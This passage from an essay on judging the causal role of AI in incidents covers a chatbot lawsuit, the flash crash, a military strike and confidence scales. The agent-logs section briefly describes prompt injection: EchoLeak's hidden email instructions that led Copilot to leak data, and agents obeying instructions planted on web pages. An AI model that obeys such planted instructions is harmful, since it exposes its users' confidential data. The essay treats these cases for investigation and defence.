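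Even a striking detail is hard to interpret without a comparison. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father who is suing OpenAI over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions. He believes that ChatGPT convinced Mathias that a good character would make him suffer. The count shows that the idea was prominent in those sessions, but to judge how much it influenced Mathias, an expert would want to know who raised it first, how his messages changed, and how often it comes up when other teenagers discuss philosophy with ChatGPT and come to no harm.

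Investigators can combine statistics on similar users with evidence from the case itself. Suppose the statistics suggest a 20 percent chance that the chatbot made the difference, or odds of 1 to 4. The transcript shows that the user had given up a plan and returned to it directly after a harmful reply. If that sequence is ten times as likely when a chatbot made the difference as when it didn't, the odds become 10 to 4, or about 71 percent.

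The factor of ten would be an expert's judgement, and hindsight can distort it, because a reader who knows how a conversation ended tends to see warnings throughout it. One check is to give clinicians transcripts from users who died and users who didn't, without saying which are which. If they can't tell the two groups apart, a court should not put much weight on their reading of a single transcript.

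### The flash crash of 2010

Investigators can learn much more about a single event when computers have recorded every step. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell 5 or 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The AI Incident Database uses the event as an example of harm that a trading algorithm "causes". Two investigations based on trading records support a more complicated account.

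The US agencies that regulate futures and shares, the CFTC and the SEC, published a joint report that September. It traces how the crash began in the market for futures on the S&P 500 share index:

1. By the early afternoon, worries about European government debt had already pushed prices down, and fewer traders were offering to buy.
2. At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
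3. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began selling them, largely to each other.
4. This drove up the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster, although there were few real buyers.
5. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices steadied and then rose.

The regulators could also compare the sale with one from the previous year, when the same firm sold just as many contracts in a day using manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours that day, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. This is good evidence that the speed of the sale mattered. But the market was also under unusual stress on 6 May, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the algorithm's settings from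 that of market conditions.

Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and two colleagues tested the rival explanation that high-frequency traders caused the crash by suddenly changing their behaviour. For *The Flash Crash* (2017), they used records that identified the account behind every trade that day and on the three days before. They found that the fastest traders followed the same pattern while prices collapsed as they had on calmer days. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse by reacting to the selling. Investigators who look only for a malfunction will therefore miss ordinary behaviour that contributed to an incident.

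An investigation with detailed records can still miss a possible cause. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. The 2010 report had not mentioned him, though how much his orders contributed to the crash is disputed.

The selling algorithm probably helped cause the crash, in the sense that a slower sale would probably have avoided it. But "a trading algorithm caused the crash" is too strong if it implies that nothing else was necessary. It is also doubtful as a claim about AI, because the algorithm followed a simple fixed rule that the firm's staff had chosen.

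### The school in Minab

A much harder case is the strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Newsweek reported that Maven, an AI targeting system built by Palantir, had helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing American officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

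The companies' statements leave the system's role unclear. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That is informative only if someone who has seen the targeting records looked for such evidence. Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported. The system could still have contributed to the strike, because the person making the decision may have relied on what it displayed.

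Maven could also have contributed without making an error. If the school was on a target list because of old information, the software may have processed that information correctly. But a system that lets planners approve 1,000 targets in a day may leave them less time to check each one. Whether the AI made a difference then depends on whether a slower process would have caught the mistake. Investigators would need to know:

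- when the site entered the target list, and from what source
- the date of the most recent image that anyone had examined
- who gave a warning, when, and whether it reached the people approving the strike
- what Maven displayed about the site, and how long the reviewer looked at it
- how often planners made similar mistakes in earlier campaigns without the system.

The last item requires statistics. But even if people working without AI mistakenly target a civilian site about once in every 1,000 strikes, that base rate would not show how this particular mistake happened.

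### Several causes that were each necessary

The three explanations for Minab can all be true at once, so showing that the intelligence was out of date would not by itself clear the AI, though people often argue as if it would. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) describe a complete cause as a set of components that produces the harm only when all of them are present. For example, someone breaks a hip because an old head injury has damaged their balance, the path is icy, and there is no handrail. Removing any one of these might have prevented the fall.

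If up-to-date intelligence, attention to the warnings or a slower review would each have saved the school, all three failures pass the but-for test, and each is fully a cause of the deaths. Their causal shares then add up to 300 percent, because a causal share is the amount of harm that removing one factor would prevent, and the same harm can be prevented in several ways.

Rothman and Greenland show how this works with invented rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people a year.

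| | Non-drinkers | Drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1 | 3 |
| Smokers | 4 | 12 |

Among people who both smoke and drink, the rate is 12. If they had not smoked, it would be 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases, or 75 percent. If they had not drunk, it would be 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of every 12, or 67 percent. The shares add up to 142 percent because cases that would not have occurred without both smoking and drinking are counted in each share.

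Scientists have also made the mistake of assuming that the shares due to different causes can't add up to more than 100 percent. In the 1970s, critics rejected an estimate that 40 percent of cancers were due to people's work because the percentages due to smoking, diet and alcohol left too little over. Rothman and Greenland call this argument fallacious, because one case of cancer can have several of these causes. Arguing that human error leaves no blame for AI is wrong for the same reason.

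Two causes can also change an outcome together when neither passes the but-for test alone. Joan Dunmore lost by 0.6 points. If the fake recording and the tax story each reduced her margin by 0.4 points, she would still have lost by 0.2 points with only one of them, but would have won by 0.2 points with neither. Investigators should therefore test rival causes together as well as one at a time.

Identifying a cause also doesn't determine who should pay. Greenland and Robins point out that courts have usually made the party responsible for asbestos pay full compensation to smokers with lung cancer, even when smoking also contributed. They consider how to divide payment a legal question, not a scientific one.

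### Logs for investigating AI agents

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser or an email account, leave records that could make their failures easier to investigate than a campaign or a strike. The developers usually hold those records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what investigators would need. They borrow from aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes instead of stopping at the last error, and they sort the causes into three groups:

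- System factors come from how developers built the agent. They include its training, its standing instructions and the surrounding code that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors arise where the agent is working, such as a vague request, a faulty tool or a web page containing malicious instructions.
- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in noticing information, understanding it, choosing a plan or carrying it out. Ezell and colleagues use the term without assuming that agents think as people do.

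A single failure can have several causes. If an agent sends private data to a stranger, the developers may have filtered its inputs badly, an attacker may have planted an instruction on a web page, and the agent may have treated that instruction as its user's. Each of these could have been necessary for the leak, and each may need a different remedy.

To find out which factors mattered, investigators need three kinds of information.

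| Information | What to include in an incident report | What to keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Relevant parts, with private details removed | Complete inputs and outputs of every component, including the model's written reasoning, with times |
| System documentation and access | The exact version and settings, and links to public documents | Training details, records of changes, and secure access to the system |
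| Tools | What each tool is and what it lets the agent do | What the agent did with it, what came back, and any errors |

EchoLeak, a security flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, shows why these records are needed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led the assistant to reveal confidential information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw. Public accounts describe the attack, but they don't show whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for its user's or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. An investigator would need the logs and the model's reasoning to find out, and the record of changes to judge whether the repair was adequate.

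With the same version and settings, investigators can also rerun the incident, which nobody can do with an election. In a hypothetical test, an agent leaks data in 30 of 100 runs with the malicious email in its inbox and in 5 of 100 runs without it. By Tian and Pearl's formula, the chance that the email caused a given leak in the runs with the email is at least 1 − 5/30, or 83 percent. Investigators could check each suspected cause separately by repeating the test with a different model or a stricter filter.

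Reruns and logs have limits. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, so investigators should test an incriminating passage before relying on it. Developers may also have deleted the logs. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic usually kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing. Longer storage would help investigators but would expose more private conversations if somebody stole or misused the records. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping everything for a limited period and extending that period for riskier uses, such as agents that make financial decisions.

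Rerunning an AI system also reproduces only the system's part of an event. Investigators could replay a teenager's chatbot conversation using a safer version of the chatbot and see what reply it would have generated at the crucial moment, but not how the teenager would have responded.

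## What a more rigorous incident record would contain

The evidence needed to judge an incident's wider effects, such as logs, dated polls and turnout records, arrives months after the first news reports, if at all. A better record would therefore have two parts. The first, filed quickly, would state what happened and whom it harmed. The second would be a causal assessment that analysts add later and revise as evidence comes in.

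Most parts of the form proposed here already exist. In their reporting template, Sidhu and colleagues separate initial, follow-up and final reports, and ask reporters to mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. Reporters describe what the system did without explaining why, and list suspected contributing factors separately. The template has no place for a counterfactual or the size of an effect. The treatment of exposure and the option to give no estimate come from Mengesha and colleagues, and the scales for grading confidence come from medicine and climate science. The new requirements are that analysts choose which of the four claims they are making, name the counterfactual they used, and report the smallest detectable effect beside the estimate.

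The AI Incident Database could accept such assessments without changing its structure. Atherton and McGregor list independent assessments among the responses that editors can attach to an incident, and editors can add a short dated note about a later development. Analysts could publish the assessment separately, and an editor could link to it, leaving the 500-character description unchanged.

### The form, completed for the Dunmore recording

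Suppose analysts find 2,400 interviews with voters from before the recording appeared and 2,400 from after, and the state will publish its list of who voted in March.

| Field | Entry for the Dunmore recording |
|---|---|
| Outcome and its measure | Dunmore's margin in the official count: a loss by 0.6 points |
| Claim assessed | The recording reduced her margin, and the reduction was decisive |
| Counterfactual | The same weekend, including the tax story, without the recording |
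| Exposure | About 300,000 listeners (estimated), of whom 100,000 could still have changed their vote |
| Base rate | About half of candidates who are level in the last polls lose |
| Reference class | Late campaign contact, which persuades at most about one voter in 175. Nobody has an unselected set of late fakes |
| Rival causes | The tax story, ordinary late movement, errors in the polls |
| Design | Reach multiplied by persuasion, with a switching rate guided by experiments on other messages |
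| Estimate and range | A loss of 0.2 points, with a 95 percent range from 0.03 to 1.4 |
| Smallest detectable effect | About 8 points in the available polls, which showed no significant change |
| Confidence | Low at best. The chance that the recording was decisive is about one in eight |
| Next review | March, when analysts can compare turnout among her supporters |

The range uses the earlier assumptions about errors in reach and the switching rate, and leaves out any votes that the recording won her.

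Readers who reject one entry, such as the counterfactual or the switching rate, can replace it and see how the estimate changes.

### Three scales for grading confidence

Other fields have spent decades working out how to grade causal claims. Their scales grade different things, so no single one suits every incident.

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The use of the WHO-UMC system for standardised case causality assessment* describes the scale drug-safety officials use to judge whether a medicine caused one patient's reaction. The centre runs the World Health Organization's programme for monitoring suspected side effects.

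| Category | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other explanation, recovery after stopping the drug, a specific and recognisable reaction, and, if necessary, its return when the patient resumes the drug |
| Probable | Reasonable timing, another cause unlikely, a reasonable response to stopping |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but another disease or drug could explain the reaction |
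| Unlikely | Improbable timing, and other plausible explanations |
| Unclassified | Assessors need more data and are seeking it |
| Unclassifiable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can improve it |

The Dunmore recording could rank no higher than "possible", because the tax story broke on the same day and nobody can withdraw the recording and run the election again. A leak involving an AI agent could rank higher, since investigators can test whether it stops when they remove a malicious email and resumes when they put the email back. The scale also suits a death after conversations with a chatbot better than an election result, because it assesses harm to one person. But the centre warns that the scale cannot measure how much a drug contributed, so it could not show that an effect was decisive.

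Many groups that write medical guidelines use GRADE, which rates the evidence for an average effect as high, moderate, low or very low. In *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from other studies starts at low. Assessors then lower the rating for any of five weaknesses: bias, inconsistent results, publication bias, imprecision, and indirectness, meaning that the people or treatments studied differ from those in question. They can also raise the rating of well-conducted non-randomised studies that find large effects, according to *Core GRADE 4* (2025).

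GRADE's most useful idea for AI incidents is to rate each claim separately, because the same data can support one claim better than another. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of steroids for pneumonia, which prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval from 6 to 52. For the claim that steroids prevent any deaths, assessors don't lower the rating for imprecision, because the whole interval is above zero. If doctors consider the benefit important only when it reaches 10 deaths per 1,000, assessors lower the rating because the interval includes smaller benefits.

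In Dunmore's case, an effect would have to reach 0.6 points to be decisive, and the range from 0.03 to 1.4 includes values above and below that. Assessors would lower the rating for this reason, and lower it again because the experiments behind the switching rate tested leaflets and chatbots instead of forged recordings. Even if the rating started at high, it would end at low or below.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, rates its findings on two scales. The first is confidence, from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. The second is probability, which the IPCC gives in fixed terms where it can be estimated: "very likely" means at least 90 percent, "likely" at least 66 percent, and "unlikely" at most 33 percent. Using both scales, an analyst could say that the Dunmore recording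 was unlikely to have been decisive and that confidence in this judgement is low.

Readers tend to misunderstand probability words such as "likely" when they appear without numbers. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) surveyed people in 24 countries and found that they took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers beside the words reduced the problem, so an incident record should always give both.

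### How often assessors agree

A scale is of little use if two competent people regularly give the same incident different grades. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 if assessors always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, gave 48 suspected drug reactions from South African hospitals to four experienced assessors. Two judged each case with the WHO-UMC scale, and two used a flowchart of yes-or-no questions developed in Liverpool. The pairs agreed exactly on 34 cases with the scale (kappa 0.61) and 22 with the flowchart (kappa 0.27). The flowchart's more explicit rules did not produce more agreement, partly because the assessors answered some of its questions differently and partly because it did not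 cover situations such as a patient's death.

Agreement was much lower in a Brazilian hospital. In *Imputation of adverse drug reactions*, Varallo, Planeta and colleagues (2017) had a pharmacist and three final-year students apply ten methods to 44 cases. No method had a kappa above 0.36, and the WHO-UMC scale tied for the highest. The students' inexperience may explain some of the gap, although they had 12 hours of training.

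Practice on shared cases seems to help raters agree. In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) set three experts a target kappa of 0.5 before the main study. The experts missed it on five trial cases, discussed their disagreements, and reached 0.64 on five new ones. They reached 0.76 on the 337 drug-reaction pairs in the main study. The improvement may also reflect easier cases, since the experts rated 61 percent of those pairs "unlikely".

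Ha and colleagues also tested several versions of GPT and Gemini, whose agreement with the experts ranged from a kappa of 0.37 to 0.64. The best setup did well on "certain", "probable" and "unlikely" cases and badly on "possible" ones. Newer models may do better, but most AI incidents with a claimed societal outcome would probably fall into the "possible" category, so good average scores are not enough reason for human assessors to leave those cases to a model.

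In *A checklist designed to aid consistency and reproducibility of GRADE assessments*, Meader, King and colleagues (2014) call GRADE complex and hard to apply consistently, and they offer a checklist to help. For AI incidents, two people should complete the form separately before they discuss it, and the record should show any disagreements that remain.

### How climate scientists learned to attribute single events

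Until the early 2000s, climate scientists usually said that no single flood or heatwave could be attributed to climate change. In 2003 the physicist Myles Allen, writing in *Nature*, suggested asking how much human emissions had raised the risk of such an event. In 2004 Allen, Peter Stott and Dáithí Stone applied the idea to the European summer of 2003. They used climate models to simulate the world with and without human influence, and found it very likely that this influence had at least doubled the risk of a summer that hot.

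The calculation is the same as for the lowest value of the probability of causation, with p1 as the yearly chance of the event in today's climate and p0 as the chance without human influence. If human influence doubles the risk, it accounts for half of that risk. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies wrote that the old reply, that no single event can be attributed to climate change, was no longer true as a blanket statement. Scientists had replaced the question "Did climate change cause this?" with "How much did climate change alter the odds?", which they could answer with a stated uncertainty even though they still could not observe the counterfactual.

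The new question can still be asked in more than one way. After the Russian heatwave of 2010, one team concluded that natural variation explained most of its intensity, while another estimated an 80 percent chance that Moscow's July heat record would not have happened without warming. Friederike Otto and colleagues (2012) showed that both teams could be right, because warming had added only a little to the temperature but had made a heatwave of that size about three times as likely.

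The same thing can happen with votes. Suppose that the final margin in a race tied in the polls has a standard deviation of four points around zero. A recording that lowers a candidate's margin by 0.2 points raises the chance of defeat from 50 to 52 percent, so such recordings account for at least 4 percent of the defeats that follow them. The one-in-eight chance in Dunmore's record is higher because it concerns a defeat already known to be narrow. Both figures can be correct, so an assessment has to state whether its figure applies to any defeat in a tied race or only to a narrow one.

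Attribution researchers also guard against picking only the cases that suit them. World Weather Attribution, a group that analyses extreme weather, chooses events partly by published thresholds, such as at least 100 deaths. It also publishes its results when it finds that climate change had little effect. For example, it found that warming played at most a small part in the drought in southern Madagascar, and that poverty and dependence on rain-fed crops explained much of the suffering. In 2021 the UN's World Food Programme and many news reports had linked hunger there to climate change. Analysts of AI incidents could likewise set a threshold of exposure and study every election fake that reached, say, more than 5 percent of voters.

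### Risk, storylines and the cost of each error

Some climate scientists think that the odds-based method is too likely to miss real effects. Kevin Trenberth, John Fasullo and Theodore Shepherd (2015) proposed taking the weather pattern as given and asking how a warmer, wetter atmosphere changed its impact, an approach now called storyline attribution. Their examples include the floods around Boulder, Colorado, in September 2013. A study using the odds-based method had found no sign that climate change made such rain more likely. Trenberth and his colleagues pointed to unusually warm seas off Mexico, which had supplied the storm with moisture.

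Stott and other users of the risk-based method objected that a warmer atmosphere nearly always holds more water, so researchers using the storyline method will nearly always find a human contribution. The method could overstate the total effect if climate change also made the weather pattern itself rarer.

In *Climate Change Attribution* (2018), the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd and the historian of science Naomi Oreskes argued that the two methods guard against different errors. The risk-based method starts by assuming no human influence and so tends to avoid overstatement, while the storyline method is less likely to overlook a real influence. They thought neither method was wrong in itself, and that the better choice depends on the question and on which error matters more to the people who will use the answer.

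For the Dunmore recording, a risk-based study would compare many races with and without late fakes. A storyline would take this race as given and trace how the recording spread, who heard it and what they did next. It could show that many rural supporters stayed at home, which an average across other races would hide. But an analyst looking for the recording's influence might attribute any abstention to it. A record can include both approaches if the storyline also traces the tax story in the same detail.

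Both errors can do serious damage. In 1998 the doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues described 12 children with developmental and bowel problems. They wrote that they had not proved a link with the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, but Wakefield told reporters that he favoured separate vaccines. In England the share of young children receiving the combined vaccine fell from about 92 to 80 percent over the following years. Tobacco companies encouraged the opposite error by insisting for decades that nobody had proved that smoking caused cancer.

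Overclaiming about AI and elections can give a losing side a reason to reject a valid result. Underclaiming can leave a dangerous product or a cheap form of fraud in use. The costs depend on what someone does with the finding, and a simple rule from decision theory allows for that. If acting needlessly costs A and failing to act when the harm is real costs B, action is worthwhile when:

probability that the harm is real > A ÷ (A + B)

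Suppose that leaving the false promise uncorrected when it was decisive does 20 times as much harm as correcting it more prominently. The correction is then worthwhile if the probability that the promise was decisive is above about 5 percent, so the one-in-eight estimate is high enough. If annulling a fair election does four times as much harm as letting a distorted one stand, the threshold for annulment is 80 percent, and the same estimate is far too low. Analysts should therefore argue openly about the harms rather than adjust their estimate to encourage the action they prefer.

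### Wording the finding

Clear wording prevents much overclaiming and underclaiming. These sentences match different kinds of evidence, all from invented cases.

| Evidence | Sentence that it supports |
|---|---|
| Involvement and immediate harm only | "A cloned recording of Dunmore reached voters two days before the election. Nobody has estimated its effect on the result." |
| A change after the incident, with rival causes | "Her lead fell by two points over a weekend when two damaging stories appeared. The polls cannot separate their effects." |
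| Reach and persuasion arithmetic | "The recording may have cost her about 0.2 points (range 0.03 to 1.4). It was unlikely to have been decisive (about 12 percent)." |
| A sound comparison of many similar cases | "Late fakes probably lower their targets' support by about half a point on average. The effect in this race may have been larger or smaller." |
| A randomised trial of the product | "The chatbot increased loneliness scores by two points over eight weeks. The trial did not measure self-harm." |
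| Repeated reruns of a system | "The agent leaked data in 30 of 100 runs with the malicious email and 5 of 100 without it, so the email raised the risk." |
| A null result from a weak study | "This study found no significant change in her lead. It could not reliably have detected an effect below eight points." |
| A null result from a strong study | "The warning label had little or no effect on sharing. The study rules out a change of more than one percentage point." |

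The two null results differ in whether the study could exclude an effect large enough to matter. A training example from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, shows how to check. A vaccine prevented one case of pneumonia per 100 people, with an interval from three fewer cases to two more. The reviewers had treated any difference below five cases per 100 as trivial. Every value in the interval was below that threshold, so they could write that the vaccine "may result in little to no difference". They used "may" because the certainty of the evidence was low.

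### Objections to asking for more

Volunteers already struggle to keep incident archives up to date, and completing a 12-field form for every incident could overwhelm them. Most incidents don't need the form, because nobody claims that a wrongful arrest, for example, changed a national outcome. If one in 20 of the 362 incidents recorded for 2025 needed an assessment, and two people spent two days on each, the year's assessments would take about 72 working days. Outside analysts could do much of this work. When Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 44 people who work on AI risk and safety, 80 percent said they would apply the monitoring method themselves, and 95 percent said they would use other people's results if the methods were sound. The respondents were already interested in the subject and were only stating their intentions, so fewer would actually volunteer.

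German drug regulators don't routinely judge the cause of each adverse reaction report, according to Dubrall, Christ and colleagues (2025) in *Factors associated with the completeness of information provided in adverse drug reaction*. In a sample of 479 reports that were assessed, the causal link was rated "possible" in 234 and "certain" in only two, and was impossible to assess in 204. Mostly uncertain reports can still be valuable together, because the same suspicion may recur. According to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment*, it usually takes more than one report to identify a safety signal. The centre judges groups of reports by the criteria that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965, which include the strength and consistency of an association.

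A more serious worry is that companies and victims will report less, or later, if they think they must prove a cause. The first report should therefore require no causal proof. The US National Transportation Safety Board usually publishes a preliminary report of the facts within about a month of a serious plane crash, and gives its view of the probable cause a year or more later. US law also keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to fear them. AI incidents have no such protection. Separating the two stages would remove the excuse that the cause is not yet known, but some companies would still keep quiet to avoid bad publicity.

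Companies could also quote "low confidence" to argue that regulators should wait. In 1969 a tobacco executive wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product", and companies could use an honest assessment of uncertainty in the same way. Hiding the uncertainty would be worse, since critics would eventually find it and use it to discredit the rest of the record. It is better to publish the threshold for action beside the confidence rating, so that "not proven" isn't taken to mean "not worth acting on". Bradford Hill warned that incomplete evidence does not free anyone to postpone the action it seems to demand.

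Numbers such as "0.2 points" may also look more exact than the guesses behind them. The range helps because it spans a factor of nearly 50, which is wide enough to show how little the analysts know but still within the limit that Mengesha and colleagues set for giving an estimate. Leaving out the number would not remove the guesswork. A commentator who writes that the recording "clearly hurt" Dunmore has also guessed at its reach and persuasiveness, but readers cannot check those guesses.

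### Who holds the missing data

The hardest objection is that analysts often cannot get the information the form asks for. Each part of it has a different owner.

| Information | Who holds it | How outsiders can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Who played the recording, when and for how long | Social media platforms | Through EU law in some cases, otherwise mostly by the company's permission |
| Who made the recording | The voice-cloning company | Usually through the police or a court |
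| Who voted, though not for whom | Election officials | Many US states release the lists for approved uses |
| Survey answers by interview date | Polling companies | By request, or from an archive |
| Conversations before a death | The chatbot company, and sometimes the family | From the family, or through a lawsuit |

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers the strongest legal right to platform data. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can ask for data that is already public on the platform, such as posts and their view counts. Under detailed rules that took effect on 29 October 2025, vetted researchers can also obtain internal data by applying to a national regulator, which decides whether to order the platform to provide it. Applicants must belong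 to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, protect personal information and publish their results free of charge.

The research must help people understand or reduce "systemic risks" in the EU, which explicitly include harm to elections. A team studying a recording like the one in Slovakia could therefore ask a platform how many Slovaks played it before they voted. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request if the platform doesn't have the data, or if giving access would endanger security or trade secrets. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

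The law would not help with the Dunmore recording, because her election was in the United States and the risk was not to the EU. It also doesn't cover small platforms or the company that made the voice-cloning program, and it covers a chatbot only if the Commission designates the service. The United States has no equivalent federal law, so researchers there depend largely on companies' cooperation. For the 2020 election, Meta worked with outside academics on large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, judged the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission", because Meta's staff controlled the data and knew what the academics could ask for.

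When analysts can't get data, they should record who holds it and how much it could change the estimate. In Dunmore's case, the platform could settle how many people listened. If it confirmed 300,000, the chance that the recording was decisive would fall from 1 in 8 to about 1 in 18, because only the switching rate would remain uncertain. If it reported 600,000, the chance would rise to more than 1 in 4.
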